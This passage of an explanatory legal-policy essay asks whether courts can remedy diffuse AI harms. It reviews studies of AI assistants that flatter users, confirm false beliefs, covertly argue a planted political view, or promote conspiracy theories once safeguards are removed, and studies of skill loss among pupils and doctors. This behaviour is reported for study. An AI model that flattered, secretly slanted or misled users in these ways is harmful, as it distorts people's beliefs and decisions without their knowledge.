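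Still, a right to "mental self-determination" or "knowledge" would be much vaguer than a right to a fingerprint notice. If violating it carried a fixed payment per user, a lawyer could multiply $1,000 by 50 million users and demand $50 billion for a harm nobody had measured. Few companies would risk a trial, so the courts might never define the right. Legislators could avoid this by letting organisations seek only an order to change the product, as European consumer groups can.

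Goldberg and Hansen prefer enforcement by state attorneys general, who can investigate before they sue and let companies correct mistakes. California's attorney general reported that 75 per cent of companies that received a notice under the state's privacy law then complied. A company can add a missing disclosure after a notice, but it can't restore a skill that someone has lost. Private firms can also profit from public suits. Many states hired such firms for the tobacco litigation and promised them a share of the proceeds.

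Most of this argument is only against private damages for people without an injury, and it supports public enforcement. But Goldberg and Hansen also write that AI use should not lead to penalties unless someone used it maliciously and it caused "specific, identifiable harm". That condition would stop even an attorney general from seeking penalties over almost any diffuse harm, and their account of greedy lawyers does not justify it.

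### Courts, legislatures and schools

A final objection is that courts are poorly suited to respond to some diffuse harms. A court hears two parties, sees the evidence they choose to present, and may rule years after the events. It can award Karin damages, but it can't redesign an apprenticeship or decide how much arithmetic children should do by hand.

Other institutions have handled such changes before. England's main mathematics exam for 16-year-olds forbids calculators in one of its three papers. In 2015 the US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars, partly because an enemy might disable satellite navigation. Since March 2026 the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors has required its members to assess the reliability of AI output they use. This standard is more likely than a lawsuit to help the trainee surveyor.

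Courts often prefer this division of labour. Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* reports that an appeals court refused to revive four school districts' negligence and nuisance claims over children's mental health. The districts were dealing with the consequences of products their pupils had chosen to use, so the ruling is discouraging for anyone who claims an indirect loss.

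The institutional argument is convincing against judges inventing new rights and against damages for broad social change. It does not count against legislation, since its premise is that legislatures should handle the problem. Professional bodies also have limits. They can set standards for surveyors, but nobody sets standards for people who look up medical advice at home. A profession may also welcome a tool that cuts its costs.

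Legislatures have a more serious weakness, because they depend on voters to notice problems and punish failure. If AI makes the public worse at judging facts, voters will also be worse at correcting the damage through elections. The American constitutional scholar John Hart Ely argued in 1980 that judges have the strongest case for overriding elected politicians when the democratic process has broken down, for example when those in power deny others the vote. The case is much less clear when people can vote freely but reason badly. A judge who intervened for that reason would have to declare the voters incompetent, and judges may rely on the same AI assistants as everyone else.

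## Whether manipulation and worse public knowledge can be shown

Anyone who wants the law to act on these harms must show that they happen, and how much proof they need depends on who is suing. A private claimant such as Karin needs evidence that she was injured herself. An attorney general or a regulator can often rely on evidence of increased risk across a population, without knowing who will be affected. Some good studies show neither individual injury nor increased risk, often because they don't compare AI users with people who didn't use AI.

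### What 1.5 million conversations contain

The largest study uses a company's own records. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic. They looked for three kinds of distortion:

- *Beliefs*: Claude confirms something false or unknowable, such as a user's suspicion that her relatives and the police are stalking her.
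- *Value judgements*: the user lets Claude decide who is right or wrong, for instance whether her partner is "toxic".
- *Actions*: the user hands over personal decisions, or sends messages that Claude wrote for her.

Claude models did the grading to protect privacy, using a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". In a test, more than 95 per cent of their grades were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient standard when there are only four levels.

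Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Rates varied widely by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software development.

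These grades mostly measure potential rather than actual harm. The researchers saw only single conversations, so they rarely knew what a user valued or what she did next. They searched separately for signs that a distortion had happened, such as a user who regretted sending a message. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations, of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent, and of distorted value judgements in none. The true figures are probably higher, since few people return to tell an assistant that its advice went wrong.

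To see what such rates could mean at scale, suppose an assistant has 20 million conversations a day and the same rates apply.

| Invented example | Share of conversations | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% | 15,200 | 5.5 million |
| Signs of beliefs actually distorted | 0.048% | 9,600 | 3.5 million |
| Signs of actions actually distorted | 0.018% | 3,600 | 1.3 million |

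These are conversations and not people, and one troubled user could account for hundreds of them.

Some of the real users behind these rates may have suffered an injury that a court would recognise. Sharma and colleagues describe people who lost money, damaged their health or got into legal trouble after acting on beliefs that Claude had confirmed. Such a person has a transcript, a date and a loss, which is far more than the trainee surveyor has. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that, in the logs it examined, chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user in 37.5 per cent of their messages. A claimant could use a similar count from her own transcript, but the study's figure is weak evidence about ordinary users because it comes from conversations that went badly wrong.

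The Claude study is large, but it has no comparison group, so it can't show that Claude's users as a whole hold more false beliefs than they would if they had asked a friend or used a search engine.

Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with at least a moderate potential for distortion rose, most sharply around June 2025. The study does not establish why. Anthropic had released new models shortly before that, but the rise continued for months, and the people who leave ratings may have changed. For example, if assistants make fewer simple mistakes, fewer users will complain about them, and conversations with potential for distortion will make up more of the ratings. A state could not use this trend to prove that a particular model had made its users worse off.

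### Hidden and open persuasion

Experiments are better at showing cause. The most realistic one on political persuasion, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), found that hidden influence had very little effect. The researchers built a chatbot, which 3,160 registered voters used for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

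One open conversation moved opinion on a $1,500 monthly payment by 21 percentage points in the intended direction. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved it by 1 point, with an uncertainty range of −1.6 to 3.7. On a finer scale that combined three questions, the hidden effect was only just distinguishable from zero.

One reason is that basic income seldom came up. Four in ten people in the hidden group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app. But people whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to bring it up did not change their minds more, and weekly surveys showed no sign of a growing effect. This is evidence against the idea that small manipulations add up, at least over eight weeks. Participants also rated the slanted chatbot as slightly more biased and were a little less willing to keep using it.

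The experiment covered one subject and used a deliberately restrained instruction, and the participants knew they were in a study. A company could slant a model more thoroughly by training it, and on many subjects at once.

Holding a different opinion is not an injury, and none of the participants could prove that the chatbot had changed her mind anyway. Many American courts let a claimant rely on statistics if an exposure more than doubled her risk, because the exposure then probably caused her injury. Suppose 30 per cent of people would have supported the payment anyway. If a hidden campaign adds 1 point, only about one supporter in 31 owes her view to it. The open conversation would add 21 points, bringing support to 51 per cent, but even then fewer than half of supporters would owe their view to it.

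For a whole population, the margin of error includes both no effect and the two-point shift that was enough to create a majority in the road toll example. A regulator might do better to prove the method of manipulation rather than its effect. Velez and colleagues point out that auditors could detect a hidden slant by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions. If a company advertised a neutral assistant while secretly instructing it to argue for a policy, a state could sue for deception without showing that the assistant had changed anyone's mind.

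Writing tools may influence people more easily, because the writer has already chosen the subject. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about public questions while a biased tool offered to complete their sentences. Their opinions shifted in the direction of the tool's bias. The questions included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations with AI also had sizeable effects on actions such as signing a petition. A signature is easier to prove than a change of opinion, but neither is an injury. If someone showed that a widely used product had a similar bias, these experiments together would support a claim that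 it raises risk.

### When AI improves beliefs

The same persuasive ability can make people better informed. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and had an AI model answer their reasons, and belief fell substantially. To find out why, they then changed one feature at a time in two experiments with 2,193 people. The AI still reduced belief when people knew it would try to change their minds, when its answers were half as long, and when a single message replaced the exchange. It was much less effective when told to persuade without facts or arguments.

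This weakens any general claim that AI damages public knowledge. The father looking up a dose of fever medicine might get a better answer from a good assistant than from the dozen pages he found. A court applying the unfairness test would have to weigh such benefits against the harm.

But AI can also persuade people of falsehoods. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested 3,996 Americans on conspiracy theories they were unsure about. In the first experiment, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with its safeguards removed raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against. The standard version was about as persuasive as the modified one in both directions. People who talked to the misleading AI rated its arguments more highly than people who talked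 to the truthful one did.

The researchers measured each person's belief before and after, which is the kind of evidence Karin had from her test of judgement. Yet a false belief that causes no further loss is not damage, and a second conversation correcting the falsehoods brought belief below its starting level. The findings on prevention are more useful to a claimant. An instruction to use only accurate arguments cut the misleading effect by about two-thirds, and a later model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories. If a company left out such a simple safeguard and someone was hurt by acting on a falsehood, that person would have good evidence that the company was careless.

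### Flattery

The sycophancy that 42 states asked OpenAI about is common among AI models. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than humans did. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering or a franker model. Those who talked to the flattering model rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to make amends.

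Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Users of a flattering model ended up less satisfied with their real social contacts than users of a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they did not spend less time with other people.

An experiment on decisions points the other way. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people choices such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning before some of them consulted an AI model. The model gave 63 per cent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but it still brought people with opposite leanings closer together and improved accuracy on questions that had a right answer. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82 per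 cent had expected AI advice to push people further apart.

These results are compatible, because a flattering adviser can be worse than a frank one and still better than none. Cheng and colleagues compared flattering AI with franker AI, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared flattering AI with no AI. When Conlon and Schwardmann made their model even more flattering, the benefit shrank. Quarrels may also differ from investments, because the AI hears only one side of a quarrel and often has no correct answer to give.

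The choice of comparison is the baseline problem again, and it determines which side can use the evidence. A claimant who calls flattery a design defect compares the product with a franker version, so the experiment on quarrels helps her. If a state argues that assistants leave consumers worse off overall, the company will cite the experiment on decisions. In either case, the effects amount to a raised risk at most. If someone decides not to apologise to her sister, a court would not find that either of them had suffered damage.

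### Four weeks with a chatbot

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment closer to the situation of the companion-app user who quit her choir. Researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

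People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier at the end of the study, socialised less and depended on it more, even after the researchers allowed for their scores at the start. But the researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot, not the amount of use, so people whose month was going badly may have used ChatGPT more for that reason. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so the season could explain why participants, on average, became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less.

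The study by Fang and colleagues therefore does not prove that heavy use causes injury or raises the risk of it. But it gives a state a reason to demand a company's own tests, which may contain the randomised comparison that the study lacked.

### Whether opinions are growing more alike

Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, found that people who wrote essays with a model tuned on human feedback produced texts more similar to one another than people who wrote alone. An untuned model had no such effect.

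In later experiments, 2,939 people wrote political paragraphs with and without AI, and 11,091 others judged the paragraphs without knowing which were which (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*). When they used AI, the writers seemed more confident, better educated and somewhat more extreme. They also seemed more alike on 22 of 29 measures.

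Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found a different change in opinion. They had 100 people write about whether money leads to happiness, and heavy use of AI was associated with a nearly 70 per cent increase in essays that took no side. This is weak evidence that AI caused the change, because participants chose how much to rely on it, and those without a firm opinion may have relied on it most. A second test avoided this problem by having three models edit 86 student essays from 2021. Even when asked to correct only the grammar, the models changed the essays' meaning and shifted them in a common direction.

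Similar writing can give readers a false picture of what other people believe, but it does not prove that people think alike. The evidence from real websites is also less reliable than it looks. Many studies convert texts into lists of numbers and measure how close the lists are. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, showed that with some common software, longer texts look more alike regardless of their content.

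Liu had earlier reported that conservatives on the discussion site Reddit, unlike liberals, began to sound more alike after late 2022. To check this, he and Shu replaced each comment in a sample with a random one of about the same length, and the random comments reproduced 81 per cent of the difference. On the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, the same substitution reproduced all of an apparent convergence since ChatGPT. Better measures suggested that the two political groups on Reddit had grown more similar between 2019 and 2022, but that this had stopped before ChatGPT appeared.

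A company's expert witness would run the same check. The experiments support the claim that AI makes writing more uniform, which at most raises the risk to public debate. Nobody has yet shown that AI has made a population's opinions more uniform.

### What users' approval proves

Users often approve of conversations that worry researchers. In the Claude study, conversations with at least a moderate potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three models, 54.6 per cent wanted to continue with the flattering one, mainly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them.

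A company will present users' approval as consent and as a benefit to weigh against any harm. Under the unfairness test, a state can argue that users could not reasonably avoid the harm because they had no reason to reject advice that seemed good.

The state's argument that users could not avoid the harm seems strongest for distorted beliefs, judging by the ratings that Sharma and colleagues collected. Conversations in which a user seemed to have adopted a false belief still received better ratings than average, while those in which a user had acted against her own values, and often said she regretted it, received much worse ones. People can recognise a bad message once it has gone wrong, but not a false belief they still hold.

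The claim of manipulation is much weaker when people use AI to write. In Röttger and colleagues' study, participants preferred the AI's paragraph to one they had already written 63 per cent of the time. Most disliked the idea of AI making their politics seem more extreme. Yet in a follow-up experiment, warnings about such effects changed neither how often people edited the AI's text nor how often they chose it. Someone who has read a warning and still picks the AI's version over an alternative in front of her has come close to consenting, though her readers never agreed to be misled about her opinions. The result also poses a problem for claims about missing warnings, such as Florida's, because a claimant usually has to show that a proper warning would have changed what she did.

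Users' approval also has limits, which may protect them. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people considered the extra-flattering model less useful and enjoyed it less. This finding and the reaction to Velez and colleagues' slanted chatbot suggest that competition may discourage crude flattery and obvious bias, but not milder forms of either.

### A study that could show a decline in public knowledge

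Most of these experiments measure individual users over minutes or weeks. A decline in public knowledge would take years and would also affect people who never use AI, so a study would have to test a random sample of the population. Each year, researchers could ask people to find the right dose of a medicine or check a claim about a new law, once with any tools they liked and once without AI. Researchers would need both scores because people might be able to find out more even if they remembered less.

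To find out whether AI caused a change, the researchers could offer free access to a better assistant in randomly chosen towns and compare them with towns that didn't get the offer. The comparison would include effects on people who hear things from neighbours who use AI. Because people in the same town resemble one another, it would need more than the 9,800 people per group that a simple survey needs to detect a two-point change. If the researchers tested 100 people per town and 1 per cent of the variation lay between towns, the number would rise by a factor of 1 + 99 × 0.01, or 1.99, to about 19,500 people in 195 towns per group.

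People in the other towns would still use ordinary assistants, so the experiment would compare more AI use with less, not with none. People in all the towns would also read the same internet, so the experiment would miss any general increase in unreliable pages. To detect that, researchers would have to compare countries or languages that AI reached at different times and rule out other explanations. Short interruptions are unlikely to help. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority kept ChatGPT offline in the country for about four weeks, which is too short to reveal a slow decline.

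The researchers should publish their measures and methods in advance, and include a check like Liu and Shu's to test whether an irrelevant factor could produce the same result. If scores fell in the towns with better access, a state would have evidence that the risk had risen and an estimate of how much, but still no individual victim. If scores rose, as the experiments on conspiracy theories suggest they might, the companies would have their best defence.

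## Whether the loss of skills can be shown

Skill erosion ought to be easier to prove than a decline in public knowledge, because researchers can take the AI away and test what people can still do. Few of the studies that lawyers cite have done so, and the debate often confuses reduced effort, temporary loss of skill and permanent loss of skill. Suppose a man who used to cycle to work starts driving. He makes less effort on the way, as he intended. If the car breaks down after a year, he will be slower on his bike than he used to be. If he is still slower after two months of daily cycling, he has probably lost some ability permanently. No court would treat the reduced effort as an injury. A court might care about the temporary slowness if someone was depending on him to arrive on time, and it would take a permanent loss more seriously.

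### The MIT essay experiment

The essay-writing study that Florida cites against OpenAI is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025). The researchers divided 54 people into three groups of 18. One group wrote essays with ChatGPT, one with a search engine and one without tools, and each person completed three sessions under the same condition. The researchers recorded brain activity through electrodes on the scalp and calculated how closely the signals from different electrodes were linked, a measure they call connectivity. Connectivity was weakest in the ChatGPT group and strongest in the group without tools. ChatGPT users also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them minutes later.

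These results describe people who were using ChatGPT or had just stopped. The researchers tested former users without it only in a fourth session, when 18 of the 54 participants returned and switched conditions. Those who had relied on ChatGPT now wrote unaided and showed reduced brain connectivity in two frequency bands, which the researchers interpreted as under-engagement.

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* that a study of this kind needs about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. They also could not tell how the study had corrected for running up to 1,000 statistical tests. With the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, 1,000 uncorrected tests would produce about 50 "significant" results even if the tools made no difference. The study's results and discussion sections also contradict each other on which group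 quoted its essays more accurately in the final session.

The quoting test from the earlier sessions probably gave the most reliable result, but it proves little about ability because people find it hard to quote sentences they did not write. Stanković and colleagues add that the search engine group quoted as well as the group without tools, which doesn't fit the theory that people lose more skill the more they delegate.

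### What Florida makes of it

The Florida Attorney General's complaint makes several claims that go further than the researchers' own. It describes a "physiological" cost to users and says brain activity was "almost halved". But the experiment compared the groups' brain connectivity, and as Stanković and colleagues explain, a group with fewer significant connections does not necessarily have less active brains. The complaint also says that 83 per cent of AI users could not remember a passage they had just written, but that figure represents 15 people in a group of 18.

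The state's most important phrase is "cognitive atrophy", which it says excessive reliance on AI may contribute to. Atrophy means that an ability has shrunk, but the researchers did not test anyone's reasoning before and after months of using ChatGPT. The state also says the researchers thought a decrease in learning skills was likely. That statement is better supported, because the paper used similar words. The researchers' project website, also called *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, now refers only to "potential changes in learning skills" and calls the study preliminary.

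Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025), in *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, ask people not to use the words "harm", "damage" or "brain rot" about their work. OpenAI's lawyers will also find this helpful, because Florida has to prove harm and, in several counts, damage.

Florida's complaint says that a 2025 survey by Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft corroborates these findings. Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues asked 319 knowledge workers, people whose jobs mainly involve handling information, about tasks they had done with AI. Those who trusted the AI more reported less critical thinking. Florida writes that excessive use "leads to" weakened judgement, but the sentence it quotes from the survey says only that AI "can potentially lead to" overreliance and diminished skill. The survey relied on workers' descriptions of their own effort and did not test their skills.

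*Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) also reports that workers in the survey gave fear of bad outcomes, including legal consequences, as their most important reason for thinking critically about AI output, which is a point in favour of legal liability.

Florida's judges must check that expert evidence is reliable before a jury hears it. The essay experiment might be admitted to show that people engage less with essays AI helped them write, but it can't support a finding that Floridians have lost the ability to think.

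### Pupils, consultants and programmers

The evidence is much better for people who are still learning. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. Some classes practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, others with a version that gave hints, written with teachers' help, instead of answers, and the rest with only their books and notes. During practice, the ordinary chatbot raised scores by 48 per cent and the hint version by 127 per cent. All the pupils then took an exam without AI. Those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised with only books and notes, while those who had used the hint version did about as well as the books-only group.

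Because the researchers assigned the tools at random, they could show that the ordinary chatbot caused the lower scores. In an American lawsuit over a defective design, a claimant often has to show that the company could have chosen a safer one. The hint version would help her do this because it used the same underlying model. The pupils with the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less, so a company would struggle to argue that they knowingly accepted the loss. But the exam came soon after the practice, so the researchers couldn't tell whether these pupils caught up later.

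*PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool that helps people reflect on their use of AI, summarises a much larger and longer study, which analysed 3.2 million exercises on tutoring software over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent far less time on the kinds of problem that AI can solve, and they did worse on later supervised tests of what they remembered. This is the nearest thing to evidence of a lasting effect, but the researchers could not randomly assign students to use ChatGPT, and other things that changed for students in those years may have affected the results.

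Adults who learn with AI show a similar pattern. Chalkidis and Søgaard describe a trial in which almost 1,000 management consultants attempted data science tasks that were new to them. Those with AI did the tasks better, but were worse at answering technical questions about the skills and more confident in what AI could do. In a study of 52 novice software engineers, those with AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, without saving significant time. The effect was strongest when they used the AI passively.

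These experiments fit the trainee surveyor but are much less informative about Karin, who could choose between two quotes before she bought an assistant. They also offer employers little guidance. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a November paper on AI-assisted programming, notes that no study has traced which practices prevent this loss of understanding outside the classroom.

### Doctors without their software

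To find out whether experienced people lose a skill, researchers need a group whose performance somebody already records. Doctors who perform colonoscopies are a good example, because clinics count how often these doctors find adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer.

In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. They looked only at colonoscopies done without the AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez 2026), a review of AI and doctors' reasoning.

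Chalkidis and Søgaard describe the colonoscopies as randomly assigned, which is only partly right. Once the centres had the AI, they randomised which examinations used it. But the comparison that suggests a loss of skill, between the earlier and later months, was not randomised. The patients may have differed, and the centres were busier in the later months, so the doctors may have been more tired. Sánchez treats the result as a signal that needs further testing.

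A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. They measured how often each doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
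| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse without the AI than it had been at the start. But for the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows a fall from 28 to roughly 23 per cent, so the trial rules out a very large loss but not a moderate one. The trial also left out polyps under 5 millimetres, which are easy to miss. The inexperienced doctors meanwhile gained up to two years of practice, which could have hidden some loss, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

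Some evidence suggests that AI helps beginners learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that trainees who had learned with AI later performed better colonoscopies, though they studied only six doctors. This is consistent with the mathematics experiment because, much like the chatbot that gave hints, software that marks a suspicious spot still leaves the trainee to look at it and decide.

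Put together, the studies support different conclusions about effort, unaided performance and permanent loss.

| Evidence | Less effort with AI | Worse without AI afterwards | Lasting loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay experiment | Suggested by brain recordings and quoting | Weak evidence from 18 people | Not tested |
| Knowledge-worker survey | Reported by the workers | Not tested | Not tested |
| Mathematics experiment | Not measured directly | Shown for the ordinary chatbot | Not tested |
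| Tutoring data | Less study time | Lower scores in supervised tests | Suggested, without random assignment |
| Polish colonoscopies | Not measured | Suggested, without random assignment | Not tested beyond three months |
| Norwegian colonoscopies | Not measured | Not found | Not found |

Karin would therefore lose on causation in a real court, before she reached the legal obstacles. Her score fell between the two tests, but she would first need research showing that an assistant can weaken an adult's practical judgement. Without it, the company could blame the fall on stress, age or two years of caring for her mother.

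### Why so few people have looked

Chalkidis and Søgaard, researchers at the University of Copenhagen, argue that AI developers have neglected both deskilling and addiction. They searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found ten on threats to users' cognition or mental health. Across the four years they searched, they found two papers on addiction and none on deskilling. Seven leading developers also gave these subjects little attention in published documents about their models, compared with hate speech, weapons or factual errors.

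A keyword search can miss papers that describe the same problem in different terms, and much of the research on skills appears in medical and education journals. The counts therefore show neglect among the people who build AI, rather than in science as a whole. This neglect is still a problem because developers can run experiments on their own products that outsiders can't.

*Brainrot* offers five explanations for why deskilling gets little attention, though its authors admit that these rest heavily on their own perception. It says that companies concentrate on risks that the law already covers and on problems that affect sales. Deskilling is also hard to see in any single answer, whereas a slur or a recipe for a weapon is easy to spot. Researchers prefer problems on which they can make quick progress, and universities tend to follow the industry's agenda. If the explanation about the law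 is right, the problem is circular, because courts wait for evidence of lost skills and companies have no legal reason to collect it.

The paper's title is unfortunate because it uses a term that the MIT researchers asked people to avoid, and the paper relies partly on their experiment. The paper also treats deskilling and addiction together, although the law is much closer to recognising addiction as a harm. Addiction to AI is not yet a formal diagnosis, but the World Health Organization already recognises gaming disorder, and a similar diagnosis for AI would let users show the medically recognised damage that the Product Liability Directive requires. Nobody has proposed a comparable diagnosis for the loss of a skill, such as a surveyor's ability to write a report.

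### When a lost skill is a loss

Even a proven decline in skill may not matter, because a doctor who finds fewer growths without AI may find more with it. Sánchez cites two randomised trials in which AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by roughly 9 and 14 percentage points. Suppose AI raises detection by 9 points when it is on, and reliance on it lowers detection by 6 points when it is off. Patients as a whole then benefit if AI is used in more than 40 per cent of examinations. A hospital that uses it every day would be right to keep it, even if the Polish result is correct.

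Whether the doctor has suffered a loss depends on the baseline. Her unaided performance is worse than it was two years ago, but she is better off when judged by how well she and the software now do together, and so are most of her patients. Judging her with the software is reasonable as long as it is available and somebody notices when it goes wrong.

That last condition can fail without anyone losing a skill. *Cognitive Debt* (2026), a mathematical model of reliance on AI, distinguishes what people can do unaided from the work they produce with AI but could not reproduce, verify or correct themselves. For example, a translator who knows French might start selling AI translations into five languages she doesn't know. A test of her abilities would show no decline, because her French is as good as ever, but she can't check most of what she sells.

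Her customers are safe as long as they can still find someone who reads Finnish. The problem becomes collective when everyone makes the same choice. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) explains that some programming researchers use "cognitive debt" to mean a whole team's loss of shared understanding of its software. Suppose five programmers maintain a hospital's booking system. Each can sensibly let AI write a part she doesn't understand, as long as a colleague understands it. If everyone relies on a colleague this way, eventually there may be nobody who can tell why the system is cancelling appointments. No programmer could claim compensation for losing that shared understanding, because it didn't belong to any of them.

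A society needs enough people who can tell when the software is wrong, even if not every surveyor can write a report unaided. A private claim is badly suited to protecting that shared skill, because it covers only what one surveyor lost. It would compensate him for a skill he may never need again and give nothing to the people who will live in the houses.

### Patients, professionals and pupils

Three existing interests come closest to protecting skills. Patient safety has the firmest basis because it protects bodily health. If a doctor negligently misses a growth and the patient develops cancer, the patient can sue. The doctor's having once been better at finding growths is no defence, because the law judges him by the standard of a reasonably competent colleague.

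The patient could not win her case on the Polish figures alone. Suppose 40 per cent of patients have an adenoma. The doctors would then have missed it in 11.6 per cent of all patients before the AI arrived and in 17.6 per cent afterwards. Even if the AI caused the whole difference, only about a third of the later misses (6 out of 17.6) would be due to lost skill, and the patient would need evidence about her own examination to show that hers was among them. The figures would be more useful against a hospital that knew about them and still switched off the AI without retraining its doctors.

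A deeper weakness is that the legal interest in patient safety protects patients poorly if the whole profession loses skill, though it protects them well against one deskilled doctor. Under *Bolam v Friern* (1957), an English doctor is generally not negligent if he followed a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts. Judges can reject a practice that makes no logical sense, but rarely do. If most doctors found fewer growths unaided, so would the competent colleague with whom the court compares him.

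Duties of professional competence can prevent that decline, because a regulator can enforce them before anyone gets hurt. They already apply to people who fail to check AI output. The Florida Attorney General mentions that courts fined lawyers $10,000 in California, $5,000 in New York and $1,000 in Florida after they relied on ChatGPT's research. In the California case, that research included invented precedents. But the courts punished the lawyers for failing to check, and a lawyer who checks every citation could still lose the ability to construct an argument.

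Aviation has a rule that protects the skill itself. An American pilot normally may not carry passengers unless she has made three take-offs and landings at the controls in the previous 90 days. Medical regulators could require some colonoscopies without AI each year, and the surveyors' institution could ask trainees to write a few reports by hand before they qualify. Such a rule would probably work better than warnings about the dangers of AI. Sánchez describes a trial in which doctors trained in AI literacy still followed a model's wrong advice.

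Competence rules cover only regulated occupations, however, so no regulator could require Karin to choose a supplier unaided four times a year.

The evidence is strongest for skills that people have yet to acquire, and the right to education concerns these skills. In a 2021 case about pandemic school closures, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that children have a right to schooling that supports their development, including a minimum standard of teaching. The judges took seriously a learning loss that affected millions of pupils at once, but they upheld the closures because of the danger to life. American federal law offers less protection. In a 2020 case about failing schools in Detroit, an appeals court recognised a right to a basic education that gives children access to literacy, but the full court set the ruling aside within weeks, after the parties had settled.

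If a German school replaced most of its teaching with a chatbot that supplied answers, its pupils might have a constitutional complaint, and the Turkish experiment would be useful evidence. But a pupil could not use the constitutional right behind that complaint against the company whose app did her homework, and the right would not help her ten years later if she forgot at work what the school had taught her.

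## Whether anyone can be held responsible when many lawful acts add up

Even if a court accepts that Karin has lost some of her judgement, or that public knowledge has got worse, the claimant still has to connect the loss to somebody. Each AI company can reply that its competitors would have caused the same loss without it. The Dutch government made a similar argument about its small share of the world's emissions when Urgenda sued it, and lost. But Urgenda wanted an order to cut emissions, and a claimant who wants damages has to prove more.

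### Ten companies and a five-point threshold

English and American courts usually start with the "but-for" test. In the UK Supreme Court's *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011), Lord Phillips said the basic rule is that a claimant must show she probably would not have suffered the damage but for the defendant's wrongful conduct. Robertson (2009) explains that the judge applies the test by imagining a world in which the defendant behaved carefully and nothing else changed, then asking whether the claimant would probably have escaped the injury.

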